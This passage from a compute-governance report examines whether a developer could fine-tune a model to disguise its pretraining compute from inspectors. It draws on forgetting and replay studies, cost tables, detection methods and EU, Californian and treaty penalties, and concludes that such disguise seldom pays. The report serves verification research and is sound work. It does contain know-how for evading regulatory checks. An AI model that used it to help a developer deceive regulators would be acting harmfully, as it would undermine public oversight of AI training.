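Basins also widened during pretraining in the 127-million-parameter model, which seems to contradict the progressive sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found. The two studies overlap only slightly in training length. Chen, Wei and colleagues trained to about 160 tokens per parameter, where the range for Springer and colleagues' most fully reported model begins. They also followed a single run over time, whereas Springer and colleagues compared separate finished runs. The running example, at 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, falls in the range where the evidence conflicts.

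The flat middle of the basin appears only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. When Chen, Wei and colleagues instead scored the probabilities the model assigned, performance declined smoothly, as it does in the noise tests. A developer who cares about benchmark scores can therefore change the weights further before seeing a decline than one who cares about loss.

### Output change as a predictor of forgetting

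Output distance might predict forgetting better than weight distance does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* while comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each method on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. As scores on the new task rose, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier ability, while those trained on supplied answers lost a great deal of it.

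They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods, and settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y)/p(y)),

where p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to output y and p(y) is the fine-tuned model's. If the original gives two answers a probability of one half each and fine-tuning changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. A change to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.51.

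To compare predictors cheaply, they trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They fitted a curve for each candidate and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounted for:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.96 |
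| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, while small ones sometimes caused a lot. In the language models, the curve for output distance had an R² of 0.71, but the comparison with weight distance comes from the small network.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether output distance affects forgetting or is only correlated with it. In the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even number, so many sets of labels are fully correct. They found the fully correct set closest to the original model's outputs and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so changing the output distance while holding accuracy fixed did change the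 forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker relationship between output distance and forgetting. It also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. On a general-knowledge test, supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by 11.1 points but cut its average on unrelated tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 14.6 points and left the unrelated average almost unchanged. Across two smaller models, however, the correlation between output distance and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation.

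Some individual results run against the rule. After one supervised method trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on general knowledge, the divergence was 39 and the drop was 34.6 points. After training on arithmetic puzzles, the divergence was 797 but the drop was only 25.3 points. Divergence is summed over every token of an answer, so differences in answer length between the tasks may explain part of this. In every case listed, reinforcement learning still had a much smaller divergence and much less forgetting than supervised training.

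Chen, Razin and colleagues trace the advantage of reinforcement learning to its training data, which the model generates itself during training. They had a model write fresh answers before each pass through the data and trained it only on the correct ones. This supervised method caused little or no more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting was still severe when the model wrote its answers only once, before training began.

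The developer in the running example does not need the model to learn anything. If forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs move, the developer could disguise the model with almost no loss of ability wherever a compute signature can change while the outputs stay the same. But we can't tell from these experiments whether any compute signature can change that way, because the training that caused the least forgetting also seems to have changed the weights very little. Shenfeld and colleagues found that many reinforcement-learning updates were too small to change weights stored in a common 16-bit format.

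### Replay and Apple's scaling law

Replay directly limits output distance because the model keeps training on the text for which it is supposed to preserve its predictions. The most detailed measurements come from an Apple paper, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025). It pretrained five GPT-2-style models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, each on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter.

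They then trained each model on 12 kinds of text, including arXiv papers, source code, emails and legal documents. For each kind they used five amounts of new text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five shares of replay: 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5%. All 1,500 runs used full fine-tuning at a constant learning rate, one thirtieth of the pretraining peak. They recorded each run's results when the model best predicted unseen text from the new domain, before it began to memorise its training examples.

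Forgetting was the rise in loss on the pretraining text, and it followed

L = L₀ + A × D^b / ((1 + Bp) × N)^a + E.

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of new tokens available and p is the share of replay. The constants A, B, E, a and b depend on the domain. More new text increases forgetting because the model trains for longer before reaching its best point. A larger model forgets less, and replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + Bp times as large would.

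For arXiv papers, Bethune and colleagues found a = 0.74 and B = 544. With 1% replay, (1 + Bp)^a is 6.44^0.74, or about 4, so the middle term shrinks about fourfold. By the same calculation, it shrinks twofold for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, and about 28-fold for generated mathematics problems, which do not.

E is a separate matter, because replay does not reduce it. For arXiv it is 0.06, and it lies between 0.05 and 0.06 in all 12 domains. With 30 million new tokens, the law gives these rises in loss:

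| Parameters | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 334 million | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the largest model, replay removes three quarters of the middle term but only about a third of the total rise. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate. Pretraining ended with a slow decline in learning rate that settled the model into a good position, and restarting at a higher constant rate partly undoes this, even if the new data are more pretraining text. A developer could probably recover part of E by gradually lowering the learning rate again at the end, though they did not test this.

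Without replay, the training data contain no information about what the model is losing, so nothing opposes the drift. Suppose that drifting a distance x raises the loss on pretraining text by ½κx², and that the new data push the model with a constant force g. With a share p of replay, the drift stops where the two forces balance, at x = (1 − p)g/(pκ). Even 1% replay therefore limits the drift, and the limit is small if the loss on pretraining text is steep (κ is large), which would explain why 1% is enough. Bethune and colleagues offer a related explanation for the size of B, that the model's features already suit the pretraining text and need little capacity to maintain.

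In one run of about 1,800 steps, 1% replay used about 600,000 tokens, around 0.01% or less of the model's pretraining text. Replay hardly affected how well the models learned the new domain, and when new text was scarce it sometimes helped by delaying memorisation. It works less well when the replayed text repeats. During a long fine-tune that reused a small sample of pretraining text, the smallest model began to memorise the sample, and forgetting rose again. The developer in the example has 20 trillion tokens to draw on, so it would not face this problem.

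Accidental replay probably also explains why Llama-2-7B lost so little ability when Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on mathematical web pages, which are mostly English prose.

The law has limits that matter for a 100-billion-parameter model. Its average prediction error is 0.49% of the total loss. At a loss near 3, typical for models as small as those tested, that is about 0.015, or more than a tenth of the rise in the largest model without replay. For 100 billion parameters, the law gives a middle term of about 0.002 even with no replay, but this extrapolates to a model almost 80 times larger than the largest one tested. All five models also had similar numbers of tokens per parameter, so the study can't show whether longer pretraining weakens the protection. Each run stopped when the model had learned the new text as well as it could, whereas a developer disguising its model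 would stop when the signature had moved far enough.

### What replay might do to a signature

Replay seems to weaken the argument that hiding the amount of pretraining is self-defeating, since it lets a developer train a model further with very little loss of ability. But replay is itself more pretraining, on the same text and with the same objective, so it might hold a signature where pretraining left it, or push it towards the value for an even longer run. Replay would then preserve the evidence along with the model's ability. This counter-argument is an inference that no published experiment has tested.

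The second possibility is weaker. A fine-tune of 20 billion tokens with 1% replay would add 200 million tokens of pretraining text to the example's 20 trillion, or 0.001%. A signature would have to be far more precise than those described so far to reveal so small an addition.

There is some indirect evidence that replay holds a signature in place. Among the web-text runs in the OLMo 2 experiments, the singular vectors rotated least in those that used mostly replay. Borodin and colleagues also varied the share of mathematics in the one-billion-parameter model's continued pretraining from 0 to 100%. Raising it usually lowered accuracy on language tasks, so replay preserved ability there too. But the singular values barely changed with or without replay, so these runs can't show whether replay would keep them from changing under training meant to change them.

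Replay resists a weight change only if the change worsens predictions on pretraining text. In the small network at the start of this section, replay would resist raising the first unit's output weight, because that changes the output. It would not resist rescaling, which multiplies the norm of the input weights ninefold but leaves the output the same. Replay would preserve a signature that depends on what the model has learned, as the spectrum does in the toy network of Springer and colleagues, where hiding a late-learned feature means losing it. A signature that is only a by-product of the training recipe could change freely, and replay would then make it easier to disguise by limiting other damage.

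The published evidence does not settle whether the candidate signatures depend on what a model has learned or on its training recipe. Damage from rounding seems more likely to depend on learning, because it tends to grow as a model learns finer distinctions. But changing the optimiser reduced that damage in the experiments by Watts and colleagues, so at least part of it depends on the recipe.

The experiment proposed earlier, with two models of the same design and one pretrained for twice as long, could settle the question if it also varied replay. If some signature separates the two models, a researcher would fine-tune the longer-trained one with replay shares of 0, 0.1, 1 and 5%, both on an ordinary new domain and with the signature as a target. The researcher would record the loss on pretraining text, benchmark scores and the signature at regular intervals. A control run on pretraining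 text alone would isolate the effect of restarting the learning rate, which produces E and might shift a signature by itself.

If replay holds the signature still, raising the replay share would reduce both forgetting and displacement, and the ability lost per unit of displacement would stay about the same. If the signature is a by-product, raising the replay share would reduce forgetting but leave displacement unchanged. A result from small models might not apply at 100 billion parameters, so the researcher would need to repeat the experiment at two or three sizes to see whether the relationship holds.

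## The compute a disguising fine-tune would use

For the developer in the running example, a single full fine-tuning run on 20 billion to 2 trillion tokens would use between 0.1% and 10% of the compute of the pretraining run it would disguise. This range can't yet be narrowed because nobody has measured how many tokens it takes to shift a compute signature. The whole effort could use far more compute than a single run, because the developer would first have to find a run that works.

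### One run

A step of full fine-tuning involves the same operations as a step of pretraining, so the 6 × N × D estimate applies to both. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each token takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

| Run | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.1% | $12,000 |
| Medium fine-tune | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1% | $120,000 |
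| Large fine-tune | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10% | $1.2 million |
| Pretraining | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 100% | $12 million |

The prices assume a rate of about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. This comes from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which puts the cost of training with 10²⁶ FLOP at around $100 million. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives a similar figure, pricing the hardware for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at $1.6 million, or about $1.20 per 10¹⁸. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Rahman's covers the purchase of hardware that could be used again and leaves out electricity.

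A leading company could easily afford any of these fine-tunes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The large fine-tune would be a noticeable expense for a smaller developer or a state with few chips, but it would still be a tenth of what they have already spent on pretraining.

### Finding a run that works

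The table applies to a developer that already knows which data, learning rate and number of tokens will shift the signature without ruining the model. In practice the developer would have to try several combinations. Biderman and colleagues, whose comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning supplied many of the forgetting figures, found that an exhaustive search over learning rates was crucial for both methods. Thinking Machines ran a separate learning-rate search for every condition it tested.

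In the 2024 comparison, Biderman and colleagues trained a separate model for each of eight lengths between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens, because each length needed its own learning-rate schedule. One method on one dataset therefore took about 52 billion tokens, or 2.6 times the longest run. They did this for full fine-tuning and three ranks of LoRA, on both code and mathematics. By the 6 × N × D estimate, allowing for LoRA's lower compute use, all these runs together used roughly a sixth of the compute that Meta used to pretrain the model, while the longest single run used about 1%. A developer with one goal would need fewer runs than researchers comparing methods, but would be aiming at a signature that an inspector might not have disclosed, whereas the researchers could measure their results on published benchmarks.

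Suppose that the developer tries five learning rates with each of four data mixtures, which makes 20 trials before the final run. The bill depends heavily on whether short trials are good enough:

| Final run | Final run alone | With 20 trials a tenth as long | With 20 full-length trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 200 billion tokens | 1% | 3% | 21% |
| 2 trillion tokens | 10% | 30% | 210% |

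The percentages are shares of the pretraining compute. The number of trials is only an illustration, but AI developers normally use more compute for exploration than for the final run. Denain and Wu (2026) reach that conclusion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using evidence that became available when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. The rest of the R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release.

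Short trials can mislead a developer about the best learning rate. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA did best on instruction data at the highest rate that stayed stable for the planned length of training, so the best rate for a short run may be too high for a long one. Similarly, Thinking Machines reports that the best rate for LoRA was about 15 times that for full fine-tuning in runs of under 100 steps, and about 10 times in longer ones. Thinking Machines also used data from 14 models to fit a formula that predicts a good learning rate from a model's width and family. Such a formula could shorten the search, but it predicts the rate at which a model learns best, and the rate that best shifts a signature could be quite different.

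### Measuring, comparing and repairing

After each trial the developer would have to measure the model's ability and its signature. Neither measurement takes much compute. Biderman and colleagues had their models write 50 answers to each of the 164 HumanEval problems. If the model in the example wrote 1,000 tokens per answer, at 2N operations per token, the test would use about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.01% of the smallest fine-tune. Computing the singular values of every weight matrix would take roughly 10¹⁶ operations, about as many as training on 17,000 tokens.

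Finding the value to aim for takes much more compute. The developer claims 10 trillion tokens, so it needs to know what the signature looks like after 10 trillion. A checkpoint from the middle of its own run wouldn't show this reliably, because the learning rate was still high when the developer saved it. Training a comparison model of the same size on a complete schedule would use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the compute of the original run. That model would match the developer's claim, so the developer could declare it truthfully.

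Smaller comparison models would take less compute. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model a tenth as large needs a hundredth of the compute. Two 10-billion-parameter models, one trained at 100 tokens per parameter and one at 200, would together use 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1.5% of the original pretraining compute and more than the medium fine-tune would use. The developer would then have to assume that the signature behaves the same way at ten times the size. The inspector faces the same problem, and a developer might reasonably expect the inspector to have no better comparison models than the developer has.

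The last step is repair, in which the developer might have to repeat some of its post-training, the instruction and safety training that normally follows pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of fine-tuning at typically under 1% of the cost of pretraining, and sometimes under 0.01%. In the example, 1% would add $120,000.

Repair training also moves the weights, so it might in principle move the signature back, but the available measurements suggest that it would hardly do so. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports how far several developers' post-training stages moved the weights, as a fraction of the weights' norm. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a stage that trained the model to prefer the better of two answers moved them by 0.085%, and a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers moved them by 0.053%. Mirsky's inequality limits the change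 in the singular values to the same fractions of the norm. However, repair on ordinary pretraining text would add to the pretraining total that the developer is hiding.

### Whether LoRA would use less

LoRA needs fewer operations for each token. In full fine-tuning, a third of the 6N operations go on working out a correction for every weight. LoRA skips most of that work, because it corrects only its two thin matrices. For a square matrix of width n and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines counts 3n² multiply-adds per token for full fine-tuning and 2n² + 6nr for LoRA. The ratio is

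2/3 + 2r/n.

With n = 10,000, roughly the value for a 100-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, the ratio of LoRA's compute to full fine-tuning's is 0.67 at rank 16 and 0.72 at rank 256. LoRA stops saving compute at a rank of about 1,670. The count leaves out attention between tokens, which takes the same compute under both methods, so LoRA saves proportionally less on long texts.

LoRA uses fewer operations than full fine-tuning, but it doesn't necessarily cost less, because developers pay for chips by the hour. On a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning. They used a public software library that they had not optimised, and expected that better code could narrow the gap. At that speed, a LoRA run on 20 billion tokens would cost about $14,000 in chip time, compared with $12,000 for full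 fine-tuning. Based on the operation count alone, the LoRA run would cost about $8,600.

LoRA's main attraction is that it needs less memory. Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes for the example's model. By Biderman and colleagues' method, an adapter with 1% as many parameters would need about 0.2 terabytes. The saving matters to someone with a handful of chips, but a developer that has just pretrained a 100-billion-parameter model has plenty of chips.

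LoRA may also need more tokens. On Python code, Llama-2-7B learned about as much from 20 billion tokens with rank-256 LoRA as from 4 billion with full fine-tuning. At that model's width of 4,096, LoRA takes 0.79 times as much compute per token as full fine-tuning, so it used about four times the compute for the same result. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needed no extra tokens as long as the training data fit within the adapter's capacity. By its rule of thumb, a rank-256 adapter on the example's model could hold about 8 billion tokens, and even the smallest fine-tune in the table would exceed that.

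These comparisons concern learning new text, but the developer wants to hide how much pretraining the model had. LoRA could use less compute per token and still never reach the target for a signature based on the whole spectrum, because of its low rank and the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found.

### How many tokens a shift would take

No published study reports how many tokens it takes to shift a compute signature by a given amount. The nearest evidence is the continued pretraining of OLMo 2 models by Borodin and colleagues, who trained a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion more tokens after its original 4 trillion. It is unclear which row of the cost table this corresponds to. For the example's model, the equivalent is 20 billion tokens if the absolute number matters, 100 billion (0.5% of 20 trillion) if the share of pretraining matters, and 2 trillion if tokens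 per parameter matter. The largest of these would take 100 times as much compute as the smallest.

The spectra in that experiment barely moved, so settling the scaling rule would only give a number of tokens that fails to shift the signature under training that wasn't meant to shift it. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation for this purpose. It proposes using the shape of each layer's spectrum to trace which models share a pretrained parent, and tests whether that shape survives post-training. Evidence that a signature resists ordinary training is encouraging for an inspector, but it doesn't show how much compute it would take to change the signature on purpose.

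Training aimed directly at a signature could need far fewer tokens than ordinary training, or could fail however long it runs. Some signatures may be changeable without any training, since rescaling a network's units changes a layer's norm. If a signature is closely tied to what the model learned late in pretraining, the developer might have to undo that learning to hide it, and the lost ability would matter far more than the number of tokens used.

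### Distillation as an upper limit

The compute a developer would sensibly use on the disguise is limited by an alternative. The developer could keep the first model private and train a new one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model, or student, would have had a short pretraining run, so its weights would carry no trace of a long one. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss distillation as a possible loophole in compute thresholds, including the case where a developer never releases the larger model, the teacher.

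Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related techniques can cut training compute by up to about ten times. The estimate is generous. Part of the evidence is that some student models are about ten times smaller than their teachers, which does not show that an equally good model can be trained with less compute. Other support comes from reinforcement-learning agents, one of which matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Their most direct comparison, between distilled and ordinary language models of equal performance, shows a saving of 60%. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

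The teacher also has to generate the student's training data. Each token takes one forward pass, or 2N operations, and training a student of the same size on that token takes 6N. Generating the data therefore adds a third to the student's training compute.

| Assumed saving | Student's training | Generating its data | Total | Share of original pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 13% |
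| 60% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 53% |

At the prices used earlier, the developer could replace its model for $1.6 million to $6.4 million. The developer would be irrational to spend more than that on a disguise, counting both the compute and the value of any lost ability. This limit is approximate because a student model may be weaker than its teacher.

Whether disguise uses less compute than distillation depends on how many tokens the fine-tune needs, which has not been measured. If 20 billion tokens are enough, the disguise uses at most about 2% of pretraining compute, even with 20 full-length trials, and the developer would worry only about lost ability. At 200 billion tokens, disguise clearly uses less compute than distillation if short trials work. With full-length trials it uses 21% of pretraining compute, which is more than distillation under the generous estimate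 and less under the cautious one. At 2 trillion tokens, the final run alone uses nearly as much compute as the less compute-intensive form of distillation, and a search with full-length trials uses more than pretraining did. The developer would then do better to distil the model or make a true declaration.

A developer that used distillation would still have to deceive regulators about the first model's 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators cover any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. They note that the success of this route depends on how thoroughly regulators check reported compute and look for unreleased models.

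### Keeping the extra compute out of the records

An inspector with complete and reliable training logs would know the true number of tokens and would not need a signature. Disguising the weights therefore helps only a developer whose records are already missing or false. In the example, the developer leaves 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining out of its declaration. A small fine-tune would add 0.2% to the compute the developer has to keep unrecorded, and a large one would add 20%. Twenty full-length trials of the large fine-tune plus the final run would add 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the amount the developer set out to hide.

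Rahman points out that regulators can track frontier-scale data centres because their power consumption and physical size make them impossible to hide. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used routine chip readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, though less reliably for the hardest disguised workloads.

Ordinary fine-tunes in the logs would not look suspicious, since nearly every developer runs them. A search would be harder to explain, because it consists of repeated runs that make the model no better, each followed by a measurement of its weights, and the engineers who ran it would know its purpose. A developer might record the fine-tuning honestly and lie only about its purpose. The EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning compute towards a model's total if the aim is to enhance the model's capabilities.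 Even if a regulator counted the large fine-tune in full, the declared total would rise only from 6 × 10²⁴ to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer's risk would come from the logged training objective, since an inspector able to re-run a sample of the logged work could see that the run had been aimed at a signature.

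## What understating compute is worth, and when it covers the cost

Compute rules use thresholds, so a false compute figure helps a developer only if it falls below a threshold that the true figure exceeds. Declaring 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ matters in the European Union, where the threshold is 10²⁵, but not in California, where it is 10²⁶. The size of the gain depends on what happens to models above the threshold. Existing laws give their developers extra duties, while one proposed treaty would ban the models.

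### Laws that add duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can match the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Makers of smaller models don't have these duties.

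In Europe, then, a developer that understates compute saves the cost of doing this work for one more model, which may not be much for a large company. According to the European Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice on these duties and are already following it.

The developer in the running example would lie mainly by not notifying the European Commission. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can learn this before training starts, because it should estimate a run's compute when planning it. The developer would also have to put a false figure in its technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request from makers of smaller models too.

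A model whose declared compute is below the threshold can still fall under the duties, because the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. A developer would disguise a model to keep abilities that the declared run would not have produced, but unusual ability would prompt the Commission to look.

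The developer also has lawful ways to get some of the same benefit. It can notify the European Commission and argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, though it has to supply the evidence. It can also distil the model, since the Commission doesn't count the teacher's training towards the student's total, although duties may still apply to the teacher. The threshold itself may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, that tens of models were about to cross it, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. If the Commission raises the threshold above 1.2 × 10²⁵, the developer in the example will have taken an unnecessary legal risk.

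A disguising fine-tune would add to the model's cumulative compute, even if it made the model worse, because the guidelines count any compute that directly updates the weights. They also treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run, including work it pays others to do, as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example's model, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would be 2 × 10²⁴ by the declared figure, so the understated figure would place a provider's duties on some customers who did not owe them.

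Regulators also have to allow for honest mistakes, since providers' estimates should be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could in good faith have used up to 7.8 × 10²⁴, which is well below the example's 1.2 × 10²⁵. But a provider that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ could in good faith report about 9.2 × 10²⁴, so the Commission would struggle to prove bad faith against a developer that had exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold by a fifth.

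Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model can bring the same fine. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, and it is more than the roughly $12 million the example's developer spent on pretraining. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

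California and New York set higher compute thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. The example's developer would gain nothing under either law by understating compute unless its model had used more than eight times as much.

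Penalties in California are also much smaller. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation for developers that make unlawful statements, fail to publish required documents or report incidents, or break their own safety frameworks. That is less than the $1.2 million cost of the largest fine-tune in the cost table. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption could cover a developer that miscounted its compute, but one that had also trained its model to match the false figure would find it very hard to claim good faith.

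### A treaty that forbids the model

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft a much stricter regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement aims to prevent the creation of AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead it and verify each other's compliance. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs (training after a model's pretraining) above 10²³ FLOP, and it would require advance approval for runs above 10²² FLOP.

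Many developers already use more compute than these limits allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The model in the example used twelve times the cap. Its developer would have to declare about 9 × 10²³ FLOP to pass, and would gain a model that no compliant party could train.

The fine-tune used as a disguise would itself break the treaty. At 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the post-training cap allows the example's model about 167 billion tokens, so a fine-tune of 200 billion would be illegal. Even the smallest run in the cost table, at 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, would need approval, which requires the developer to hand over its training code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A run aimed at changing a compute signature would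 be unlikely to be approved, so the developer would have to hide the fine-tune as well as the pretraining.

Distillation would also exceed the cap, because training a student as good as the original would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the generous estimate.

### The inequality

Understating pretraining compute pays if

G > L + C + p × F.

G is the value of escaping the rule, and L is the value of the ability the model loses when the developer disguises it. C is the cost of the extra compute, including the search for a run that works. The last term is pF, where p is the chance that a regulator discovers the lie and F is what the developer then loses, including the penalty and any part of the gain it has to give back.

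Suppose a company with turnover of €1 billion would save €9 million by escaping the duties. The disguise costs €1 million in compute and €2 million in lost sales, and the maximum fine is €30 million. The company comes out ahead only if p, the chance of discovery, is below (9 − 3)/30, or 20%. All the figures except the fine are invented, but they show how easily a modest chance of discovery can cancel a modest gain.

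The inequality treats the lie and the disguise as a single decision, and they are two. A developer can file a false figure and leave the weights alone. Once it has decided to lie, the fine-tune is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of discovery enough:

(p₀ − p₁) × F > L + C,

where p₀ is the chance of discovery without the fine-tune and p₁ the chance with it. In the example just given, the disguise would have to cut that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

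At present, fine-tuning a model to hide how much pretraining it had would probably barely reduce the developer's chance of being caught. An inspector is far more likely to find the lie through chip records, documents or employees than through the weights. Fine-tuning doesn't change those other sources, and it may add to them, because records of the fine-tune, or an engineer who worked on it, could reveal the developer's intent. That would raise both the penalty, F, and the chance of being caught, p₁.

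The best argument for disguising a model anyway is that inspection methods may improve. An inspector who keeps a copy of the weights can retest them years later, and a developer who has published weights can't take them back. So p₀ should include the chance that a reliable method appears while someone still has reason to use it. But the developer would have to choose its disguise before knowing what that method measures.

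### How much ability the developer can afford to lose

The ability term can be made more exact, without putting a price on it, by measuring it in compute. Suppose that T is the true pretraining compute, D is the declared compute, and ability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same. If the disguise cancels the benefit of a share ℓ of the true compute, called the compute-equivalent loss, the model performs like an undisguised one trained with (1 − ℓ) × T.

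The honest alternative is a model trained with D and declared truthfully. The disguised model is better only if (1 − ℓ) × T > D, which rearranges to

ℓ < 1 − D/T.

The condition doesn't depend on how steeply ability rises with compute, but the developer needs that slope to work out how much measurable damage a given ℓ represents. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough answer. In their fit, the part of a model's loss (its prediction error) that shrinks with more training is 410.7 divided by the number of tokens raised to the power 0.28. This is 0.094 for 10 trillion tokens and 0.077 for 20 trillion, so the second 10 trillion tokens lowered the loss by about 0.017. A disguise that raised the loss by that much would cancel all of their benefit.

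| True compute 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with | Tokens per parameter | Largest tolerable compute-equivalent loss | Rise in loss that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴, the declared figure in the running example | 100 | 50% | about 0.017 |
| 10²⁵, the most an honest developer could use under the EU threshold | 167 | 17% | about 0.004 |
| 9 × 10²³, just under the proposed treaty cap | 15 | 92.5% | about 0.083 |

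The last column extrapolates from much smaller models and shorter runs, so its figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but their order of magnitude is still informative. In the experiments by Bethune and colleagues, a rise in loss of 0.05 to 0.06 remained after replay. If the same rise occurred at 100 billion parameters, it would eliminate all of the advantage in the first two rows and part of it in the third, unless the developer could reverse part of the rise.

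The second row is the fairer comparison for a company in Europe. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties honestly could train with almost 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would have no reason to stop at 6 × 10²⁴. It would give up only the last sixth of the example's compute, and a disguise would be better than that only if it did almost no damage. Declaring 6 × 10²⁴ also requires a larger displacement than declaring a figure just below the threshold, for the same legal effect.

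The only direct measurement of a compute-equivalent loss comes from OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, its checkpoint with 3 trillion pretraining tokens did about as well as one with half as many, a loss of 50%. That equals the limit in the first row, so a developer who lost as much would gain nothing.

The 50% loss may not apply to the example, a much larger model with a fifteenth of the tokens per parameter. At OLMo-1B's ratio, extra pretraining adds so little ability that a small loss cancels the gain from a lot of compute. The fine-tuning was also of an ordinary kind that an honest developer would do too, so the figure is little evidence of how much more damage shifting a signature would do. Even if the loss were 50%, the developer in the third row would keep the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost seven times what it had declared.

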